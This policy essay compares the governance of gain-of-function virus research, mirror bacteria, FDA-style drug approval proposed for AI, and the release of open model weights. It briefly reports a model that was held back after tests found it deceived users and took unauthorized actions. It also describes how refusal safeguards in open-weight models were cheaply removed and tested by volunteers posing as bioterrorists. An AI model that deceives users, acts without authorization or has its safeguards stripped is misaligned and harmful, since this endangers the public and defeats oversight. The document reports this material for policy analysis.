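The argument over dangerous viruses starts before anyone proposes releasing them, because nobody intends to. In the 2000s the bird flu virus H5N1 killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison wanted to know which genetic changes might let it spread among mammals, so that health agencies could watch for those changes in nature. Both laboratories had US government funding, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Both produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as a stand-in for people.

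When the two teams submitted their papers to *Nature* and *Science* in 2011, the journals' editors asked the US government's biosecurity advisory board to review them. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage because of possible misuse. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that the board asked the teams to hold back publication because it feared the details could help someone build a weapon. Both papers appeared in 2012, after the board reviewed revised versions. By the time the board reviewed the work, the viruses already existed and many people knew roughly how the teams had made them.

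In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such work for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. They wanted time to explain the work and to let governments settle the conditions for resuming it, though they had never accepted that it was too dangerous.

The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, stopping new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. This "gain-of-function" research was a tiny share of work on infectious disease. About 18 NIH projects seemed to qualify.

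### Two estimates of the same risk

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and health security specialist Thomas Inglesby supported the pause and tried to estimate the risk. They began with accidents at US laboratories that handled especially dangerous agents. These laboratories had reported four infections among staff at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

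Published models put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying this by 0.2% gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year that the work causes a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated the deaths. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. They assumed that 1% of infected people would die if the virus were much weakened, and 60% if it were as deadly as H5N1 had seemed to be. The low figures give about 17 million deaths and the high ones about 1.6 billion. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrects the range they first published and rounds the low figure up to 20 million.

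Finally, they multiplied the chance of a pandemic by the deaths it would cause. A 0.01% chance of 20 million deaths gives 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, and a 0.1% chance of 1.6 billion gives 1.6 million. The actual number would be zero in almost every year, and the expected number is large only because a pandemic would kill so many people.

They acknowledged that the estimate could be too high or too low. It might be too high because most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra protections, or because a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. It might be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years included time in laboratories at other biosafety levels, while the four infections did not include any from those laboratories.

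In January 2015 Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* gave a much lower estimate for his own laboratory. He noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the risk below one infection per 70,000 worker-years and then reduced it for each of his laboratory's precautions. With ten people working there, he expected less than one infection every million years. After reducing the estimate further for the chance of spread, he expected an infection to pass to someone else less than once every 33 billion years.

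The two estimates of the chance of an outbreak differ by a factor of about 40 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, challenged nearly every assumption behind the gap:

| Fouchier's assumption | How much it lowers the risk | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only virus infections, per worker | about 14 times | This drops bacterial infections but keeps the time spent on bacteria |
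| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs help | 10 times | No data support the number |
| Vaccination protects staff | about 3 times | The accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection after exposure | 5 times | The record already reflects prompt treatment, and the drugs may not work on an altered virus |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 times | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely, and only if someone notices the infection |
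| Quarantine limits contacts | 100 times | Again, someone must notice in time |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 times | The experiments were supposed to reveal the danger to people |

They also corrected the statistics. If nobody has seen an accident in *n* worker-years, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, not 1/*n*. (This is the same arithmetic that requires 3,000 harmless trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.)

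The correction only changes the answer by a factor of three. A bigger problem is that Fouchier multiplied together the risk reductions from each precaution, as if each would still work when the others had failed. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed three incidents in which staff had sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. The people who received it had no reason to use sealed cabinets, take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. If such a mistake caused an infection once in 10,000 laboratory-years, and the infection had a 5% chance of spreading widely, there would be one pandemic per 200,000 laboratory-years. That rate is far higher than Fouchier's, even if every precaution inside his laboratory works.

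Quarantine also depends on workers reporting accidents. In 2016 a graduate student in a level 3 laboratory at Washington University pricked her finger with a needle while working on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. She reported the accident only after she fell ill and was diagnosed (Patrick and Barton, 2024, *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*).

Fouchier had a stronger point when he objected to applying average accident rates to an unusually careful laboratory. He was also right that the true death rate of H5N1 was uncertain, since doctors may have missed mild cases. The true risk for a laboratory like his is probably below Lipsitch and Inglesby's range but far above his own figure. That risk is still alarming, given how bad the outcomes could be. In the example above, the mislabeled samples alone would account for about 100 expected deaths per laboratory-year,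 even with the lower death toll of 20 million.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the research achieves. Fouchier observed that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, so nature is by far the more likely source of the next one. This supports the experiments only if they help people prevent or prepare for a natural pandemic. CDC scientists said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret studies had identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether those strains were more dangerous than others, and that nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance. They thought the experiments should be compared with what the same money could achieve in safer flu research or vaccine development.

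### From review to prohibition

The government lifted its pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposed research before funding it. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the review covered enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly virulent and capable of uncontrollable spread among people, but not viruses found in nature. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the government to publish its reviews before experiments began and to have senior officials sign off on approvals.

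A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy. The government issued that policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, in July 2026.

Under the new policy, federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct one. If a project only has the potential to produce one of these outcomes, the researchers and their institution must assess its risks and benefits and submit a plan for avoiding that outcome. An independent board then advises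 the agency on whether to fund it. Researchers who think their project is outside the policy must attest to that in writing, and the board may audit up to a quarter of those statements each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

This is a much higher bar than any government sets for an engineered crop. The check comes before the organism exists, and careful containment does not make prohibited work acceptable. The board must name its members and report its recommendations publicly every year, which partly provides the openness Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted. But it doesn't have to publish a review before the experiment begins.

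Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of dangerous gain-of-function research, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and pointed out that it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make the country worse at responding to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who favor tighter rules fear that the wording is too vague.

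They have a point, because the policy applies to outcomes that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", and experts could disagree about whether that means one chance in ten or one in a thousand. The opening also calls the prohibited research unacceptable in any circumstance, but under a footnote to the definition, reviewers should weigh its contribution to medical countermeasures. A researcher studying how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics could easily be unsure which rule applies. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review board are in place.

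Like the NIH's 1976 guidelines, the policy cannot stop a company that takes no federal money, and the government acknowledges that closing this gap would require new legislation. NIH may soon replace the 1976 guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that covers all biological hazards, engineered or not, and loosens the rules for low-risk work.

### Mirror bacteria

The new policy also bars federal funding for creating "mirror organisms". Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses only one of the two. Proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and DNA and RNA contain "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms.

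Biologists have made individual mirror molecules for decades. The body breaks them down slowly, so they could serve as long-lasting drugs. Some researchers hoped to build a whole mirror cell. But in December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, including several who had once shared that goal, warned against building one in a paper in *Science* and published a 299-page technical report with the evidence.

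The researchers worried that nothing in nature would keep a mirror bacterium in check. Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognize their hosts the same way. Both might fail to recognize a mirror version. Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) quotes the paper's worst case, in which mirror bacteria cause "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans. The researchers did not predict this, but they said they could not rule it out, and they doubted that laboratory safeguards would be reliable enough.

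They therefore asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence emerges that they would be safe. This puts the whole burden of proof on anyone who wants to make one. That burden would be very hard to meet, because researchers can test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules but can't observe how a mirror bacterium behaves without creating one.

The main scientific doubt is how well a mirror bacterium could infect other organisms. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says it would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have noted that the reversed molecules that help it evade immunity could also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells. These are good reasons to doubt the worst case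 but weaker reasons to build the organism, since a mirror bacterium that infected only a few species could still do permanent damage, and the main benefits are available from mirror molecules alone.

So far the restraint seems to have held. In July 2026, Focus.ua's *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея* reported that scientists knew of no group actively trying to create a mirror organism. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that almost everyone agreed creating one was a very bad idea. Scientists have continued to discuss limits at meetings in Manchester, Paris and, in September 2026, Singapore. The research organization RAND has proposed a strategy to ensure that nobody anywhere creates one.

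### Why the restraint held

In a column for Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan attributes the mirror-life researchers' restraint to five conditions, and he thinks AI development meets none of them. The field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain. No commercial money had gone into creating mirror organisms. The researchers were few enough to coordinate, and no state was racing to create the organisms first. The pioneers were also willing to give up their own work. Kate Adamala, the paper's lead author, had been one of four lead scientists on a large US government grant for mirror cell research.

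Matthan suggests that the restraint might have failed if any of the five had been missing, but a single case can't show that. The H5N1 dispute also involved a small group of researchers, little commercial money and no open race between states. But the leading researchers believed they could do the work safely, and their voluntary pause ended after a year. This suggests that agreement among the pioneers matters a great deal, and that few researchers and little money are not enough.

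Mirror life has also been unusually easy to give up. The 2024 authors thought that creating it was at least a decade away and would require large investments, so nobody has had to abandon a nearly finished project or a profitable product. The useful mirror molecules remain legal, and progress on them, in synthetic biology and in AI will probably make a complete mirror cell easier to build. Restraint will be harder when a laboratory could finish one within a year or two, especially if it has private funding that the American ban does not cover.

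## Drug approval and the proposal to copy it for AI

Many critics of the AI industry want AI developers to bear the same burden of proof as drug companies. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA agrees that it is safe and effective, and the company pays for the studies. Congress added the safety and effectiveness requirements 24 years apart, each after a disaster.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, mainly for children with strep throat. The company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a chemical also used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died before FDA staff retrieved the last of it, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI that begins with this history. At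 the time, the FDA could act against a dangerous drug only after it went on sale. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

Thalidomide showed both the value of that law and its weakness. Doctors in West Germany and dozens of other countries gave the sedative to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and it injured more than 10,000 babies. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. Each request restarted the review period, and the company never got approval. But it had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug, which the law barely regulated, and *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected American births at 17. In 1962 Congress tightened control over trials, required proof that a drug works, and ended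 approval by default, so a company must now keep its drug off the market if its evidence leaves the FDA undecided.

A company tests a new drug on animals first and then on people in three phases. Phase I usually gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, most of them healthy, to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase II tries it on up to several hundred patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, followed drugs through this process between 2011 and 2020. About 52% passed phase I, 29% of those passed phase II, and 58% of the drugs still left passed phase III. The FDA then approved 91% of the applications it received. Overall, about 8% of the drugs that entered human trials reached the market, after 10.5 years on average. Wouters, McKee and Luyten estimated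 in 2020 that a new drug costs a median of about $1 billion to develop, including the cost of failures, though some other estimates are more than twice that.

The FDA's final decision stops few drugs, but companies choose their trials knowing what the agency will demand. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that most of the cost of approval comes from these trials, not from the decision. A company also has to return to the FDA with its next drug, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

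Even a large trial misses rare harms. If 3,000 people take part, half get a placebo, and none of the 1,500 who take the drug suffers a particular harm, the trial can rule out only rates of that harm above about 1 in 500. So the FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and it can demand further studies, change the warnings or withdraw approval. These controls are weaker than the approval process. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

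### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a drug that harms people or does nothing for them, or it can hold up one that would have helped. The first error still happens under the 1962 rules. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it five years later after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

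Newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug, but people who die waiting for a good one are harder to identify. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market think tank, describes these unseen deaths as an "invisible graveyard" and argues that this difference makes the FDA too cautious.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure that loss in 1973. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States in the decade before the 1962 law, and about 16 a year afterward. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have arrived without the law, and concluded that the law had caused nearly all of the drop. He thought patients had gained little in return, because doctors would soon have stopped prescribing useless drugs anyway. He judged that, on balance, the law hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

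His critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962. It also fell in Britain, where the rules were looser. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States between the early and late 1960s, and about threefold in Britain. That suggests the law caused only part of the drop. Useless drugs had not disappeared by themselves, either. The FDA later reviewed 3,443 products launched between 1938 and 1962 and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

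Thalidomide is good evidence for a safety check before release, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the US market under the 1938 law. It doesn't settle this dispute, though people often cite it as if it did, because Peltzman was attacking the later requirement to prove that drugs work.

### One threshold for every disease

Any trial can give the wrong result by luck. By convention, a drug that does nothing should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what limit would do patients the least harm overall.

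They measured harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Using national data on injuries from medical treatment, they put the harm of taking a useless drug with side effects at 0.07 per patient. The harm of missing an effective drug depends on how bad the disease is, and they calculated this severity, *s*, from deaths and disability among people who have it. They also assumed even odds that the drug works. If a useless drug passes with probability *α* and an effective one fails with probability *β*, the expected harm per patient after the trial is:

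½ × (0.07*α* + *sβ*)

They added to this total the harm during the trial, which grows with the number of participants because some may be taking a useless drug while everyone else waits. A stricter threshold lowers *α* but raises *β* unless the trial gets bigger. For each of 25 deadly diseases, they looked for the threshold and trial size with the lowest total.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
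|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5% threshold is about right for HIV, far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. In a pancreatic cancer trial of the size shown, it would miss about 19% of effective drugs, while the best threshold would miss about 1%. By the formula above, the usual threshold leads to roughly five times as much expected harm as the best one for pancreatic cancer, but only about a quarter more for prostate cancer. In the published version of the paper, which has the same title, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2%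 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, and a useless drug with a 2.5% chance of passing one has only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. That is stricter than the best threshold even for prostate cancer, so the bar is too low for milder diseases only where the FDA accepts a single trial, as it often does for cancer drugs. The best threshold also depends on the assumption that a drug has even odds of working, and one that looked unpromising in phase II should face a stricter test. But a single threshold still can't suit both pancreatic cancer and diabetes.

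These calculations use national records of how often people die of each disease and how often treatment injures them. Nobody has comparable figures for frontier models, which is one of the main difficulties in copying drug approval for AI.

### The proposals

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested an FDA-like system for AI to Congress. Later that year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, published *Safe before sale*, in which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop examined what AI regulators could borrow from the FDA. They wanted developers of the most capable models to prove safety to a regulator with direct access to the evidence. The checks would run from development through use, and industry fees would help pay for them.

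*Certified Safe*, which borrows mainly from aircraft certification, would require approval before training and again before release. To get permission for a training run above some large amount of computing power, a developer would have to describe the model, forecast how its abilities would grow and show that its security measures were in place. While the regulator monitored the training, it would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a card setting out how the developer could release it and which protections had to stay in place.

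The first gate has no close equivalent for drugs, though the FDA must clear a drug before people take it in trials. Carpenter and Ezell explain that AI might need such a gate because someone could steal the weights of an unreleased model and use them, whereas a failed drug usually sits on a shelf and endangers nobody. The developer could also use the model internally without telling the regulator, a risk that *Certified Safe* lists among the main obstacles to its plan.

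Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, calls for compulsory vetting of frontier models before release, with those that fail kept off the market. He is open to vetting by either licensed private auditors or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that already tests models when developers volunteer them. He acknowledges that a government office could be slow and that the White House could pressure it, while auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees could approve models too easily. He also writes that he doesn't want to give the government a standing veto, which is hard to reconcile with blocking every model that fails. He seems to want a veto with published rules and time limits, in place of the improvised one he thinks the White House already has.

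In an October 2026 podcast, Geoffrey Hinton said that drug companies do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA and that AI needed at least something similar, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. *Certified Safe* projected in 2024 that training one leading model would cost $1 billion by 2027, so adding Hinton's figure could double the cost. In a later Guardian interview, he asked for "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm, as Tom's Guide reported. This goes beyond the 1938 standard because a developer would have to prove benefits as well as safety. Sexton, by contrast, asks only whether people could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

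### How well drug approval fits AI

Carpenter, a political scientist, has written a history of the FDA. He and Ezell ask which features make drug approval workable, and then whether AI shares them. They take no position on whether the benefits of drug approval outweigh its drawbacks.

Drug regulators approve a particular molecule, and thousands of patients take the same one, so doctors can pool what they learn about it. But customers can alter an AI model after its release by training it further on new data or connecting it to software that lets it act for longer without supervision, and either change can make it more dangerous. It's unclear when the altered model should count as a new product, or how far the original's test results still apply to it.

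Defenders of approval can answer that a regulator could approve a model only for particular uses, as the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions. The release card in *Certified Safe* would do much the same for a model. But the FDA relies on doctors and pharmacists to keep use within sensible limits, and even doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other purposes. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI has no established profession to limit use in this way. The answer works best for models whose weights stay with the developer.

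A second difficulty is that nobody has defined a safe model. Drug reviewers know most of the places to look for harm, such as the liver, and side effects are common enough in large trials for statisticians to estimate their rates. AI experts may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone estimate their probabilities. Testers can also only test for scenarios they think of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, examiners stress-tested financial firms but didn't test for a large enough fall in house prices.

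The usual reply is to define safety more narrowly. *Certified Safe* proposes defining it as a list of requirements, though it concedes that writing a complete list is a major challenge. A partial list could still help. Reviewers in 1938 couldn't have predicted most of the ways a drug might injure someone, but they could have caught the poisoned elixir with an ordinary toxicity test. An approval process for AI could start with the existing tests of hacking and biology, though it would be much less useful against dangers nobody has thought of.

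A bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, but a dangerous AI ability can harm people who never used the original model, because another group can steal the weights or build something similar. For that reason, Carpenter and Ezell think agreement between countries matters much more for AI than for drugs. Rejecting a model in the United States would give little protection against a copy in a country with no AI regulator.

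Finally, tests may not predict what a model does in use, and the regulator may not know which tests the developer ran. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, outside scientists and a government registration. An AI developer could get a worrying result on its own machines and tell no one. Tests can still find serious faults. Shortly before Hinton's podcast appeared, OpenAI held back a new model because tests had found that it deceived users and took actions they hadn't authorized, Entrepreneur reported. But OpenAI chose the tests and made the decision itself, and a company with less money or a closer rival might have decided differently.

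### What Carpenter and Ezell would keep

An approval system for AI may still be possible. The FDA gained its powers in stages. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from sale, a 1938 law added a check before sale, and a 1962 law required evidence of effectiveness, as doctors and statisticians were learning how to run good trials. AI regulation could develop in the same way. Governments could start with registration, reporting duties and a shared system for recording incidents, and use what they learned to design better tests. They could add the power to block releases later, if the tests became good enough to support those decisions.

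Some conditions already favor drug-style approval for AI. Training a frontier model takes huge data centers, which are hard to hide, and few companies can pay for them. Foreign AI rules may also converge with American ones, as European drug rules did. European regulators used to accept weaker evidence than the FDA, but they moved toward the American standard, and many observers now consider them the stricter of the two.

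Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in this gradual approach. Drug law improved after disasters that killed or injured thousands of people but left the country able to pass a better law. If the first AI disaster were bad enough, there might be no good way to recover and apply the lesson. This is the best reason to require some kind of approval before the tests are ready. But approval based on poor tests could give false reassurance, so a government that took this route would have to be open about what the approval did not cover.

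### The dispute in the White House

For a few weeks in 2026 the Trump administration seemed to favor the idea. In early May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that AI models should reach the public only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. That support faded quickly, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). The president was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but called it off that day, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead in AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to him in the hours before.

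Unlike drug approval, the draft Trump rejected would have let companies choose whether to submit their models, and one clause ruled out compulsory licensing. The order he signed in June is also voluntary, and it cut the government's time with each model from 90 days to 30, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

In July, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's former AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He said that making companies hire a team of lawyers before they could launch a model would hinder the AI revolution, iFeng's *特朗普前AI顾问：总统反对严厉监管 不会设立专门审批机构* (2026) reported. Yet the government had intervened in individual releases weeks earlier, making Anthropic withdraw its most powerful model and OpenAI delay one of its own, according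 to the same article.

Krishnan's complaint about delay is the most common objection to copying the FDA. In Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, the technology commentator Alain El Kareh argues that a drug can take ten years to reach patients, while a new generation makes an AI model obsolete in about six months. He adds that only the largest companies could afford a billion dollars of testing. He would make developers buy insurance instead, which would give insurers a financial reason to judge each model's safety.

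The ten-year figure overstates the problem, because most of that time goes on trials, in which researchers have to wait and see what happens to patients. The FDA aims to finish its own standard review in about ten months, and a priority review in six. Testers can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once and finish many tests in days. Review would also affect few companies, since the proposals cover only the most capable models. Still, El Kareh estimates that a model is out of date in less than ten months, and laboratory tests can't reveal harms that appear only after millions of people have used a model for a year. Sexton, who supports vetting, concedes that government agencies can be far too slow. His example is a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia had started using it. He would put time limits on decisions to block a model,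 which would help only if the agency had enough staff to meet them.

By September Hassett was backing a different model of oversight. He endorsed a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to place independent observers inside AI companies during training, and compared them to bank supervisors, according to Anews' *White House economic adviser downplays market risks from AI safety warnings* (2026). Such observers could meet one of Carpenter and Ezell's objections, because they would see tests that a company might otherwise keep private. They could also start work without a settled definition of safety. But bank supervision takes many people, with more than 60,000 examiners across American government agencies by Carpenter and Ezell's count. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton would raise to at least $100 million. The observers would also need some distance from politicians.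 By November, staff at CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, were informally reporting to an office of the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

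## Publishing model weights from GPT-2 to the open models of 2026

Publishing a model's weights is the closest AI comes to releasing a living organism, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer can ask websites to stop distributing them, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can still pass them on directly. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer checks before release.

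### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the strongest versions. The company feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts. It published the smallest of the four versions, with 124 million parameters, that month, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI planned to use what it learned from each model to judge the next, and to give the public time to adjust.

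Four universities studied the model during those nine months. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate news stories written by GPT-2. When the researchers picked the most readable stories, people found those from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger models credible about 75% of the time, close to the rate for real New York Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found that credibility differed less between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million versions, which suggested that the last release would add little. A center at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it quickly picked up each ideology. The University of Texas studied how to detect the model's text, and the University of Oregon studied the model's biases.

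OpenAI also built a detector that was right about 95% of the time on a test where half the passages came from GPT-2. The detector would be less useful on a real website. If GPT-2 wrote one post in 100 and the detector misjudged 5% of human posts and 5% of GPT-2 posts, people would have written about five out of six of the posts it flagged.

OpenAI's staff watched online forums for misuse of GPT-2. They found people discussing misuse, including a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had carried them out. Most of those people understood little about the technology, and OpenAI thought press coverage of the model had prompted their interest. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not observe what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

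Critics called the caution hype. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. The full model has been public since November 2019 and has not become known for any serious harm, so the fears look exaggerated for GPT-2. But OpenAI could not have known that in February, and waiting to check only delayed the public's use of a text generator by a few months.

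The other criticism was that delay is pointless if someone else can build the same thing. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy no longer protected anyone once OpenAI had described the method. Releasing smaller versions first can delay access to the full model's capabilities only until a capable rival publishes.

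### Leaks and stripped safeguards

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access in a staged release. Outside testers could then report bad results without worrying that the developer would end their access. But developers kept making that choice themselves, and they had trouble keeping early access limited.

In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, over the internet before publishing the weights. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved, and within about a week a copy was circulating on a public forum. A company that sends the full weights to hundreds of people relies on every one of them, much as StarLink's makers relied on every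 farmer and grain elevator.

In July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 after training the model to refuse harmful requests. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* that versions without those refusals appeared within two days. Retraining the largest version to remove the refusals cost about $200, while Meta's original training run had cost roughly $5 million.

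Gopal and colleagues then asked 17 volunteers to pose as bioterrorists and question both the original and an altered version of the model. The original nearly always refused, and the altered one nearly always tried to help. No volunteer got a complete plan in the one to three hours allowed, though one came close. This is good evidence that safeguards are easy to remove, but much weaker evidence of added danger, because no comparison group used only a search engine. Later trials of biological uplift included that comparison.

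Removing safeguards has since become routine. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the usual name for a model altered to stop it refusing requests, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

The US government considered restricting open model weights in 2024 and chose not to. At President Biden's request, the Commerce Department studied the question, and its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published a report that July. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act later if needed. This approach put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to stop a release. It also assumed that monitoring would reveal dangers in time, even though restrictions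 would not affect models that people had already downloaded.

### The marginal-risk test

The NTIA, like most people on the permissive side of the debate, was concerned with marginal risk. An open model that explains how a virus spreads adds little danger if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a test with six steps and tried it on two kinds of misuse:

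| Step | Finding flaws in software | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat and who poses it | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| Measure the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping came first, and one older bot produced over 100,000 images |
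| List existing defenses | Defenders use the same tools, pay for reports of flaws and layer their protections | Social media sites take down known images |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model | Vast numbers of images, made with little skill, and real victims |
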